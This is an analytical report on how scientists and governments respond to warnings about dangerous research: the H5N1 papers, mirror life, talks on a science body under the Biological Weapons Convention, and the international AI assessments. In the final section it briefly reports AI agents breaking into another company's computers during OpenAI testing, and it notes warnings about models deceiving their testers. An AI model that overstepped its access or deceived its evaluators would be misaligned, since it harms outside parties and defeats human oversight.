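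The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, its advisory body on dual-use research, to review the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general findings without the details that would let others repeat the work. The next month 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause, more to explain the work than to reconsider it. In the same statement they defended the research as safe and important to public health.

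In February 2012 the WHO invited 22 people to Geneva, including Fouchier, Kawaoka and many other influenza specialists. The group preferred to publish both papers in full after a delay, partly because nobody had a workable way to give the missing details only to those who needed them. There was also a diplomatic reason. In 2011, after years of argument, governments had agreed to share influenza samples through the WHO in return for a share of the benefits, and countries that had supplied samples could reasonably have resented being denied the results.

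The American board then reviewed revised versions and reversed its position, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

The two groups had much the same facts, but the American board's job was to think about misuse, while most of the people in Geneva worked on influenza. Neither group could overrule the other. The 12 to 6 split also suggests that a board with slightly different members might have decided differently.

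The warning was specific, since it concerned two particular manuscripts, but it came late. The viruses already existed, so the board could only warn that they might be stolen, escape or be imitated. None of these is known to have happened, which is mild evidence that critics exaggerated the danger of publishing, though a decade or so without an attack is weak evidence about the risk of a rare event.

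The response was mixed. The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year, and in March 2012 the US government ordered its agencies to review the dual-use research they were funding. It went further from October 2014 to December 2017, suspending new funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS. But the suspension followed a series of accidents in federal laboratories, which probably influenced its timing more than the 2011 dispute did.

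### The mirror life warning

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. In a mirror organism, which nobody has yet made, all these molecules would be reversed.

The first warning about mirror life had almost no effect. According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), scientists writing in *Science* in 1992 said mirror organisms would have built-in immunity to attack from normal life, and urged anyone hoping to make them to think about this first. Most biologists did not take the danger seriously because the idea was so far from practice. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to design and build mirror cells, and Chinese and European public funders supported related projects.

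The American grant followed a workshop in February 2019, where about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists looked for exciting, high-risk ideas to fund. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who attended, told Ornes that everybody thought mirror bacteria were "cool" and that nobody in the room was an immunologist or infectious disease specialist. Chemists also had not realised how close biologists were getting to building cells from scratch, and biologists did not know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become.

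The doubts came from people working on biosecurity. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, had begun looking into catastrophic biological risks around 2016, and in 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study such risks, including mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt explained the danger of mirror life over dinner to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would find a mistake in his reasoning. Relman could not find one, and neither could the ecologists, immunologists and microbiologists he asked next.

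Through late 2023 and early 2024, a growing group of specialists tried to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. They included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had shared the 2019 grant and has since admitted she was embarrassed not to have raised the risks first. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was sceptical at first because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. But the cells that first detect an invader rely on receptors that are "handed". If those cells missed a mirror bacterium, the body might never make antibodies against it.

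In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, alongside a 299-page technical report (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They argued that mirror bacteria would probably evade many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and would face little attack from the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. They also did not trust containment, because accidents happen even in high-security laboratories and someone could remove any safeguard built into the organism. Medicines might protect some people, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems with them.

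Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to make mirror life was at least a decade away. They recommended that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria not be allowed and that funders refuse to pay for it. They also wanted to stop anyone from making a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. They asked for no new restrictions on research into individual mirror molecules, some of which may make longer-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

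Much of the warning's credibility comes from who signed it. Several of the 38 signatories had wanted to make mirror organisms, and most had been sceptical of the danger. Their support adds weight to the warning, but less than 38 independent judgements would, because the group had worked through the same arguments together and anyone who remained unconvinced had no reason to sign.

### Objections to the warning

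Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, doubts that mirror bacteria would do well in nature. He told Scientific American, in *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, that they would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage". Mirror bacteria would be unable to use much ordinary food. Adamala and colleagues accept this but reply that many environments, including the bodies of potential hosts, contain enough nutrients that have no handedness.

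Another objection is that immune systems may detect reversed molecules more easily than the warning suggests. Sugar chains called glycans occur in both left- and right-handed forms in nature, even on pathogens, and immune systems can recognise both.

Researchers can test some of this without using a mirror cell. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, ran computer simulations in which few existing antibiotics worked against mirror versions of their targets. Ireland reports that the evidence on immune evasion is less certain, and that Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the centre, wants laboratories to check it next. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the record of an American workshop in September 2025, lists many more open questions, including how quickly an immune system would respond and whether mirror organisms would be vulnerable to natural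 predators. One participant said that significant evidence for judging the threat was lacking, and another said it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk.

Scientists disagree most sharply over how much research to restrict. Adamala and others would have research stop short of making mirror ribosomes, the mirror-image versions of the cell parts that assemble proteins. Adamala thinks the remaining steps to a living organism would be fairly straightforward once someone had one. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms are far beyond present-day science and that mirror ribosomes could produce useful medicines more efficiently than chemistry does. Ellington places the danger at about "position 382" on a list of threats to humanity, but the National Academies record Ellington as the participant who said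 that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

The case for a ban is much stronger for mirror bacteria than for mirror ribosomes. Chemists can make mirror molecules without mirror bacteria, so banning the bacteria would sacrifice very little, and even a small chance of catastrophe could justify it. A ban on mirror ribosomes might deprive patients of treatments, so its supporters need better evidence that the danger is real and that few obstacles would remain between a mirror ribosome and a mirror bacterium.

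There are interests on both sides of the debate. Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life* quotes David Van Valen, the founder of a company developing mirror-image drugs, as calling most of the concerns "overblown". On the other side, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which supports discussion of the risks, receives money from Coefficient Giving and had asked for the National Academies' workshop. At an event described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), participants discussed how mainstream public funders had paid for the early science, while philanthropies concerned with existential risk had become associated with the alarm. These interests are a reason to want the immune-system experiments done by people with no stake in the answer, though they don't make either side wrong.

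### What governments and funders did about it

At a February 2025 conference marking fifty years since Asilomar, participants signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research showed convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. Meetings followed at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester, and organisers planned another in Singapore for autumn 2026.

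UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went further than most and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes the harm as plausibly catastrophic and the benefits as few, but mainly points governments to existing WHO guidance on dual-use research. In *Mirror Life*, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board argues for a global forum to define red lines well before anyone can make a mirror organism.

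Funders could act faster because they needed nobody else's agreement. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and others announced that they would not finance research leading to a mirror microbe. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public funder, went less far, adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. According to Ireland, the scientists who issued the warning do not believe that anyone is actively trying to make mirror bacteria.

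Governments have done less. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter from biosecurity groups, reports that the British government has committed to work on identifying and reducing the risks. It also reports a joint statement by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association that nobody should ever create mirror organisms. The statement binds neither government, but it is useful because a ban in only one of the two countries would achieve little. In early 2026 Fady was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not yet imposed even a moratorium on work aimed directly at mirror life.

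Policy researchers disagree about the order of the next steps. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, suggests starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could prepare for stronger government action. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, want American policymakers to begin work on legislation and treaties in parallel, because these take so long. The second plan is safer if mirror life arrives sooner than the ten-year estimate, which it may. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes George Church of Harvard, who signed the warning, as saying that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from published work. A commentary in The Straits Times, *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, names AI among the advances bringing mirror life closer.

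Most estimates put the creation of mirror life one to three decades away, but the timing is uncertain. The warning is specific about what nobody should make, but if everyone heeds it, nobody can test directly whether it was right. Experiments on mirror molecules will probably provide the best available evidence, since their results can make the danger look more or less likely.

### Conditions for voluntary restraint

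When scientists warned about recombinant DNA, and later about mirror life, few laboratories were yet doing the work, little commercial money depended on it, and the scientists could say fairly clearly what they wanted to stop. The H5N1 experiments also involved few laboratories and little commercial money, but the work was already finished, and researchers could not agree on which future experiments were too dangerous. Three cases are too few to prove a rule, though there are good reasons to expect each of these conditions to matter.

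The number of laboratories matters because a single defector can undo a pause. If each laboratory independently has a 99% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is about 90% with ten laboratories and about 13% with 200. Money matters because of Collingridge's dilemma, in which people resist limits on a technology once they depend on it. A clear line lets researchers know whether they are complying and lets others notice if they are not.

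Scientists can also give up a line of research more easily when they can get most of its benefits another way, as they can by making mirror molecules without creating mirror life. Recombinant DNA research had no such substitute, which may be why scientists paused it only briefly and then adopted rules that let most of the work continue.

AI researchers have tried to follow the biologists' example. In 2017 a group of them also met at Asilomar and drew up 23 principles. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, but no leading developer agreed to the pause. Among the biologists, Adamala has discussed parallels with AI safety in The Cognitive Revolution's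 *Don't Make Mirror Life*.

AI development meets the first condition only in part. Training the most capable models takes so much computing power that few companies can afford it, which makes an agreement among them conceivable. But a finished model is easy to copy, and a developer that has published one for download cannot recall it. According to GESDA, Google DeepMind consulted fifty scientists before openly sharing results from AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. Three million researchers in 190 countries now use AlphaFold. The company may well have judged the risks correctly, but with that many users it would have struggled to reverse the decision.

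General-purpose AI has far more commercial investment behind it than biology did in 1975. Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI two months before the pause letter, and spending across the industry has grown enormously since. Dangerous work is also harder to separate from useful work in AI. A mirror bacterium is a distinct object that most useful research can do without, but training that makes a model better at explaining chemistry to students may also make it more helpful to someone who wants to poison people. Developers cannot tell in advance exactly what a larger model will be able to do, and the pause letter's threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", did not specify how to measure power.

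Some narrower parts of AI come closer to meeting the conditions. Evo is a biological AI tool trained on genomes, and its developers excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data. Few groups were building such models at the time, and other developers could see exactly what was left out and do the same.

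## Reviewing new science under the Biological Weapons Convention

The scientists who warned about mirror life could publish in *Science* and press funders to act, but the Biological Weapons Convention had no scientific body to receive their warning. The treaty bans biological weapons made with any technology, so its members do not have to amend it as biology advances, but they need to know which advances make weapons easier to build, hide or detect. Since 2023 governments have been negotiating whether and how to set up a standing group of scientists to inform them. The governments have agreed on most of the text, but under the consensus rule any one of them can still block the whole agreement.

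### How the treaty follows science now

The members review the treaty at conferences about every five years, and under Article XII they must take new scientific and technological developments into account. Between conferences, the Implementation Support Unit, a small UN office in Geneva, does the work. It began in 2006 with three staff, and the 2022 review conference added a fourth post, but only until 2027. The OPCW, by comparison, employs about 500 people. The unit organises meetings and collects governments' declarations, which leaves little time to follow research.

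The programme quoted in a paper for the BWC Meeting of Experts (2019) also set aside two days a year for science and technology from 2018 to 2020, in meetings open to every member. *Exploring Science and Technology Review Mechanisms Under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Revill, Anand and Persi Paoli, 2021) lists complaints that a network of science academies had made about such meetings. The academies said that governments fixed the topics for five years at a time, which made it hard to take up anything new, and that invited scientists tended to describe an advance without explaining what it meant for the treaty. They also said that non-specialists took up too much of the discussion and that governments that raised specific questions did not get answers.

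The amount of science to review had also grown since the treaty's early years. Revill and his co-authors at the UN's disarmament research institute counted 492 publications on biotechnology in 1990 and 3,519 in 2018. The number of countries producing them rose from 31 to 113.

### Forty years of proposals

Calls for a more systematic review go back at least to the first review conference in 1980. In the 1990s governments spent years negotiating a more ambitious, legally binding protocol to add verification, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The support unit was one of the few institutions that members created in the next two decades.

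Interest in a science body grew nevertheless. Revill and colleagues found that at least fourteen states had produced working papers on the subject in the ten years before their study. Iran, Russia and the United States, which held up parts of the text in 2026, had all put forward their own ideas in these papers.

The 2022 review conference decided to develop the body "with a view to establishing" it, and asked a new Working Group, open to all members, to recommend how. The group had fifteen days a year from 2023 to 2026 for this and for verification, declarations, national laws, help for countries under attack, scientific cooperation and the treaty's finances. It must adopt its report by consensus, and the next review conference must then agree.

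### An open forum, a small panel or both

The main disagreement has been over who should sit on the body. In 2021 Revill and colleagues invited all 183 of the treaty's members to answer a survey, and 42 did. Of these, 39 wanted a systematic review of science, 23 preferred a body with limited membership, and 12 preferred some form of open participation. The survey probably understates support for an open body, because most members belong to the non-aligned group, but that group supplied only 18 of the 42 answers, while Western countries supplied 17.

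A small panel can examine a technical question in depth, and members who sit as individuals are freer to disagree with their own governments. Western governments have tended to prefer this design. Iran and some other non-aligned states have given more importance to a forum to which every member state can send an expert, because a panel of 25 would leave out more than 150 countries.

An older dispute over access to technology makes the choice harder. Article X gives members the right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, while Article III forbids them to help anyone acquire biological weapons. Importing countries suspect exporters of citing Article III to avoid their obligations under Article X. If a panel drawn mostly from exporting countries described a type of DNA synthesiser as a serious risk, a university in a poorer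 country might find it harder to buy one. Exporting countries fear that an international body will start to judge their refusals of export licences, which they regard as sovereign decisions.

The hybrid design is meant to satisfy both camps. Under the October 2025 draft from the chair of the BWC Working Group, each member could nominate one expert to a Review Group, which would meet for four days a year and write a broad review of the assigned topics. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 people would then consider the same topics at two three-day meetings and add findings and recommendations. A temporary group of up to 15 could bring in outside specialists for a narrow technical subject. The support unit would grow to seven people.

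The experts would serve as individuals, but only governments could nominate them to the two permanent bodies. Candidates could come from universities, companies, and defence or military organisations. A scientist from a military laboratory may understand the threat better than the other experts but also have more to keep secret.

All these bodies would work by consensus, but their reports would include minority views, so a report could go ahead even if one scientist disagreed. The draft gave governments firmer control at other points. They would choose the broad themes by consensus, and a temporary group could start only if no government objected before a deadline. The arrangement would lapse unless the next review conference renewed it. Governments are still arguing about whether renewal should require consensus, which would let a single state end the arrangement by refusing to extend it.

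### The trial in Trieste

Scientists tried out the hybrid design before governments had agreed to it. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of 150 academies, worked with the US National Academies to run a mock review of AI, according to the partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*. An online meeting in November 2023 served as the open Review Group, and a smaller group acted as the committee at a two-day meeting in Trieste, Italy, in February 2024. The organisers invited 38 participants from 32 countries and 20 online observers. The vice-chairs came from institutions in Uganda, Trinidad and Tobago, Switzerland and the United States, and the rapporteurs from Iran and Argentina.

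The meeting opened with three briefings on AI and the treaty, AI's practical uses (such as monitoring pests in South Africa), and the abilities and limits of biological AI tools. Two groups then each discussed how AI could help or harm international cooperation and how it could help or harm security.

The participants considered protein design the most immediate concern, because someone could use it to design toxins or infectious proteins such as prions. They pointed out that AI produces only digital designs, and that turning a design into a weapon takes a laboratory, equipment and skilled people. Nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a weapon with AI. The participants proposed making AI a standing item for any future advisory body, writing a primer for governments, and assigning the detailed work to a temporary group of virologists, biochemists and AI specialists.

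The participants recorded both sides of several questions without resolving them. AI might narrow the gap between rich and poor countries by making information easier to share, or widen it because using the tools well takes money and expertise. Publishing biological data would let others check the models trained on it, but some of the data is sensitive. The participants could not say which form of oversight would work, or what counts as a biological weapon when one of the tools used to develop it is software with many harmless uses. Some also worried that talk of AI would distract governments from traditional agents, which may be easier to obtain and use.

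The organisers judged the trial a success. It is decent evidence that scientists from very different countries can agree on a technical record in two days, but the conditions were easy. The organisers chose the participants, whereas governments would nominate the members of the real committee. The group also did not try to write recommendations, the part governments are most likely to fight over.

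The hybrid design worked less well. The organisers intended the online meeting to narrow the questions for Trieste, but the breakout groups raised many of the same issues and expressed the same range of views. A second stage is worth funding only if the smaller group makes more progress than the larger one.

One of the group's technical points was also soon out of date. The participants had listed as a limit of protein design tools that they did not scale up to anything as complex as a virus. The Working Group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, cited recent reports of AI designing viruses not previously seen in nature when he opened the August 2026 session, according to *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) by CBW Events, a service that has covered the treaty's meetings for twenty years. That was two and a half years after Trieste, half the usual time between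 review conferences.

### The chemical weapons treaty's board

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board is the nearest existing model. It advises the Director-General, who can ask it a question without asking every government first. The BWC has no director-general, so its member states would have to agree on the questions as well as receive the answers. Much of the hybrid design's complexity comes from this difference.

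| | Chemical weapons board | BWC committee in the October 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 25 | Up to 25 |
| Who appoints them | Director-General | Review conference |
| Who sets the topics | Mainly the Director-General | Member states |
| Who receives the advice | Director-General | Member states |
| Who can start a temporary group | Director-General | Member states, if none objects |

The board's temporary groups have covered subjects including verification, forensic methods and the growing overlap between chemistry and biology. The group on AI addressed several of its recommendations to the OPCW's staff, and the Director-General can start some of that work without a vote by governments. The BWC has four staff, who have no scientific mandate, so no official there could do the same.

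An older case better shows what governments do with the board's advice. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-like drugs into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Governments then argued for years over whether police could lawfully use such chemicals. The board examined the science several times and by 2018 had concluded that further technical discussion would add little. In December 2021 the treaty's members decided that using these chemicals as aerosols for law enforcement is inconsistent with the treaty. The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions, and Russia was among those opposed.

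The board probably helped by making it harder to call for more study. But the decision came nineteen years after the siege and took years of campaigning by Australia and other governments, so a standing board does not guarantee a quick response. The option to vote mattered at least as much as the board's advice, because the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a two-thirds majority to decide when consensus fails. Under BWC rules, the ten opponents could have blocked the decision.

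### The consensus rule at work

The BWC Working Group had planned to prepare its report by the end of 2025 or, failing that, at its second session in 2026. An article reproduced by Longterm Wiki says that a single state, which it does not name, undermined a year's progress on the final evening of the December 2024 session. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) reports that the session a year later also closed without a final report. Governments then moved five days from the August session to February 2026.

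In February delegates settled on a committee of up to 25, but they disagreed about how to choose its members and what it should write. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, thought part of the trouble was inexperience. He observes in *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) that many of the delegates who spoke had clearly never taken part in scientific advice. The wording of a question shapes the answer, and experts may know something important that nobody thought to ask about. People without experience of the process often imagine that officials simply ask a question, experts answer it and officials act. Guthrie therefore warned against fixing the form of the committee's reports too tightly in advance.

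By August the chair, Meyer, was colour-coding the draft. Green marked text that governments had formally agreed, and yellow marked text that they had agreed only in informal talks. Formally agreeing the yellow text should have been quick, but on the first morning delegations began objecting to wording they had already accepted in private. Meyer reminded them that diplomats were "paid to find language that can be accepted for everybody". He ended the day early and told them to go home and think about whether they were serious.

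When decisions require consensus, a state can withhold agreement on text it does not oppose in order to win concessions on other text. An automatic transcript of the second afternoon, the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, shows Russia doing this. The chair asked whether the review conference could draw up a list of up to ten replacement experts. Russia did not object to the idea, but withheld its agreement until other governments accepted a different paragraph in the report. It did the same with a sentence about choosing the body's chair.

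Like Russia, the United States held out, refusing wording on geographical and gender balance among the experts when every other delegation was ready to settle the question, CBW Events reports. It also took time for delegates to compare earlier documents in six languages and establish that "biannually" in a 2011 decision meant every other year. Several delegations had only one person in Geneva, so they could not follow small groups that met at the same time.

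For early warning, the most important dispute was over how often the scientists should report. Russia, Iran and Cuba wanted the committee's advice to go to the five-yearly review conference, and Russia pointed out that Article XII makes that conference responsible for reviewing science. Britain replied that holding back five annual reports until then would seriously undermine their value, and Panama and Singapore also wanted yearly reporting. If new developments arrive evenly over time, a government would wait an average of two and a half years for a five-yearly report and six months for an annual one.

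The next day a small group led by Pakistan reached a compromise. The open Review Group would report to members every year, and the review conference would receive a compilation covering all five years. Governments that wanted timely advice got yearly reports. Iran had insisted that the committee's work pass through the open group, and it got much of the structure it wanted. During the session, delegates also settled how to replace committee members who leave early and how to assign topics.

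Conflicts of interest proved harder to agree on. The October 2025 draft required experts to disclose them and set out a procedure for suspending or dismissing members who broke the code of conduct. By August the clause under discussion called only for a declaration. Meyer wondered what would happen if an expert lied, and whether to blame the scientist or the nominating government. Canada replied that scientists make such declarations routinely and that the purpose is openness, not punishment. Russia feared that governments would use groundless accusations to block experts. India cited similar worries from the Chemical Weapons Convention and suggested making the declaration voluntary. Canada has the better argument. Readers need to know who employs a biotech executive to weigh that person's advice, so disclosure is useful even without a penalty for hiding a conflict.

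### The link to technology transfers

Most governments want the science body, but they are negotiating it together with a second body that would promote scientific cooperation under Article X. In August, delegates reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions would mirror each other. Governments had disagreed over a similar idea, a committee to oversee cooperation, during the protocol talks of the 1990s. Some objected to letting the committee assess how well members met their obligations.

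India and Norway led the August talks on trade restrictions on biological equipment and materials. They secured agreement on a paragraph recalling what earlier review conferences had said about these restrictions, and on a clause against hampering members' economic development. Participants then could not agree whether national rules for transfers should be consistent with "the Convention" or with "the Convention, including inter alia Article X".

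According to the United Nations transcript of the final day, the United States argued that naming Article X but not Article III would unbalance the text. France, Germany, Britain and Japan also opposed the addition. Iran, Cuba and Belarus wanted to keep it, saying that this part of the report was about cooperation. The extra words would not change any country's legal duties, because a rule consistent with the whole treaty must already be consistent with Article X, but an importing country could quote the words if an exporter refused it a licence.

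The United States also objected to letting anyone other than member states pay into the cooperation fund. The Netherlands replied that it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the European Union could not. WHO members have failed to settle a related dispute about sharing pathogens and the benefits from them in nine rounds of talks since July 2025, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*.

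### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The offer was striking because the United States had rejected the verification protocol in 2001, but the speech did not explain what data the system would use, who would run it or what would happen if it detected something suspicious.

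According to the InterAcademy Partnership, the participants in Trieste thought AI could look for patterns in purchases and publications that suggest secret work. They thought it could also summarise governments' confidence-building declarations, if governments were willing to put them in a shared digital space. Only a little over half of the members have submitted declarations in recent years, so the summaries would be incomplete. The participants also expected people to use AI to hide illicit work and to spread false data about biological threats.

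A harder problem is that the treaty's ban depends on purpose. A laboratory may grow a dangerous bacterium to test a vaccine, but the same culture would be illegal if someone meant it for a weapon. The Trieste group doubted that AI monitoring could determine intent and expected that people would have to follow up. A system that watched 10,000 legitimate laboratories and wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce 100 false alarms, and the BWC has no inspectors to visit even one. AI might help inspectors decide where to look, but it would be a poor substitute for them.

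The chair's draft of 1 October 2025, a week after the speech, did not mention AI in its section on verification. It proposed a new working group, open to all members, to develop verification measures and consider how new technology might affect them. That group could consider the American idea. In August 2026 governments agreed on most of what the group should discuss, using the language of the treaty's ban, but CBW Events reports that the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding". Other governments may find it hard to trust a verification system whose main sponsor is reluctant to accept obligations under it.

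### The last five days

According to the support unit, governments had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report by the end of the August session. That figure overstates how close they are to a deal. Agreement on each paragraph is provisional, so if the report as a whole fails, no state has to stand by the parts it accepted. Some of the most difficult questions are also still open, such as where consensus should apply within the new bodies and how much power the annual meeting of members should have.

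As of 5 December 2026, the Working Group has not reached a result, and it has five negotiating days left before its mandate ends. *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, a notice from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), gives the dates of the final session as 7 to 11 December. The annual meeting of members follows from 14 to 16 December and will set the dates of the 2027 review conference.

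The signs of a deal are mixed. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) credits the small groups with measurable progress on the science body but describes transfer controls as deeply contested. Diplomats often save their final concessions for the last night, so a slow August session does not rule out a deal. But a week before that session, ministers from Iran and Russia, which had raised most of the objections at recent sessions, agreed to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the BWC.

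Even after a successful report, governments would have trouble appointing the first committee. The review conference is supposed to choose its members from a list compiled by the science body's chair, but the body will have no chair until the conference creates it. Governments will probably need a special arrangement for the first round. Meyer has also urged them to find a way for the 2027 conference to put decisions into effect immediately. Otherwise, some decisions might have to wait until the next conference in 2032, ten years after governments first decided to develop the science body.

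If the talks fail, governments could lose more than the science body. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he remained optimistic, but that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". In CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), Guthrie doubts that many governments would pay for another four years of talks. No other UN body could easily take over the work, and the UN AI Panel may not consider military matters at all.

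Some delegates have begun to talk privately about using a different forum. Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, because scientific advice could support investigations of alleged attacks. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so governments could create a science body under it without also settling the argument over technology transfers. The countries that care most about access to technology would have little reason to agree.

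## The international assessments of AI

While members of the Biological Weapons Convention argued over how to set up one scientific body, governments created two to assess AI. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit in 2023, and the UN AI Panel first met in March 2026. Both have warned about AI-assisted cyberattacks, models that deceive their testers, and people losing control of AI systems. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little human supervision) broke into another company's computers while OpenAI was testing them. Earlier reports had described most of the conditions behind the breach, but gave little indication of how soon those conditions would occur together or that the breach would happen during a developer's own testing.

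### The International AI Safety Report

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 asked for a shared scientific account of what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses. Yoshua Bengio has chaired the work from the start. His team published an interim report in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. The second full report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026.

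More than 30 people write the report. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and a combined draft then goes to senior researchers, reviewers from companies and civil society, and an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The published list of countries with nominees includes China but not the United States. Government nominees give technical feedback but cannot veto a sentence, and the writers decide which comments to accept. The report makes no policy recommendations. The British government's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

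The 2026 edition drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the previous edition covered, to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, partly to complement the UN's work. It also adds scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which will make its accuracy easier to assess than that of earlier editions.

### The UN AI Panel

The UN AI Panel covers more subjects, and governments had a more direct role in choosing its members. The UN General Assembly's record shows that it adopted the panel's terms without a vote in August 2025. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and those who become members must keep their disclosures up to date. Members elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

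More than 2,600 people were candidates for the 40 seats. When the Assembly met to appoint the Secretary-General's choices on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee, who it said helped manage a state-owned bank. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*.

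A majority vote was enough to appoint the panel's members, but the panel cannot require anyone to disclose information. According to the panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and US institutions produced 59 of the 107 most notable models in 2025. The panel therefore depends on US companies to share information voluntarily, even though the US government voted against it. Two Americans serve on the panel as individuals.

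The panel's members had about three months to write their first report. They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, and published the report on 1 July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the text as a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. This rule is much looser than the one diplomats follow under the BWC, and it lets the panel publish when one member disagrees. But readers cannot tell which points members disputed. In February, Britain had urged the panel to agree on a procedure for handling disagreements and publish it. The panel could simply print minority views, as the OPCW's advisory board does.

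Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, gave the panel money or other help. No AI company is listed as a contributor, although the rules would allow it.

The ban on prescribing policy is hard to obey. The panel wrote in July that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to develop safer systems, which is a recommendation by any ordinary reading. It also called a platform based at the UN "one promising option" for talks between governments and developers, and it may be right, but as a UN body it is not neutral on the question.

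The exclusion of military matters, which also applies to the Global Dialogue (the annual UN meeting that receives the panel's report), has a larger effect. The panel left out autonomous weapons, and it treats the misuse of chemistry and biology as outside its mandate where it concerns the military. The same AI system can find software flaws for a hospital, a criminal or an army, so a panel that may not study military uses will give an incomplete picture of the danger. The exclusion does not apply to the International AI Safety Report, which mentions state-linked groups among those using AI in cyber operations.

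The two assessments are less independent of each other than they look. Bengio leads both. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir advised the 2026 Safety Report and sit on the UN panel. Amandeep Gill, the UN official who coordinates the panel's secretariat, contributed to *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update on safeguards (Bengio, Busch and colleagues, 2025). The UN panel also cites the Safety Report repeatedly. The overlap in people saved time, and the panel could hardly have finished in three months without earlier work to draw on. But it also makes agreement between the two reports weaker evidence than agreement between independent ones would be.

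### The evidence dilemma

Both bodies say that policymakers face an evidence dilemma, but they describe it a little differently. The Safety Report gives equal weight to the risk that acting too early may entrench measures that don't work and the risk that waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN panel puts more stress on the second risk, that by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to use it. The Safety Report's version is more useful to an official because it also draws attention to the drawbacks of a hasty rule.

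The evidence dilemma resembles the Collingridge dilemma, but some of the evidence about AI exists early and only the developers have it. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own systems, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Developers also set the risk thresholds above which they restrict a model.

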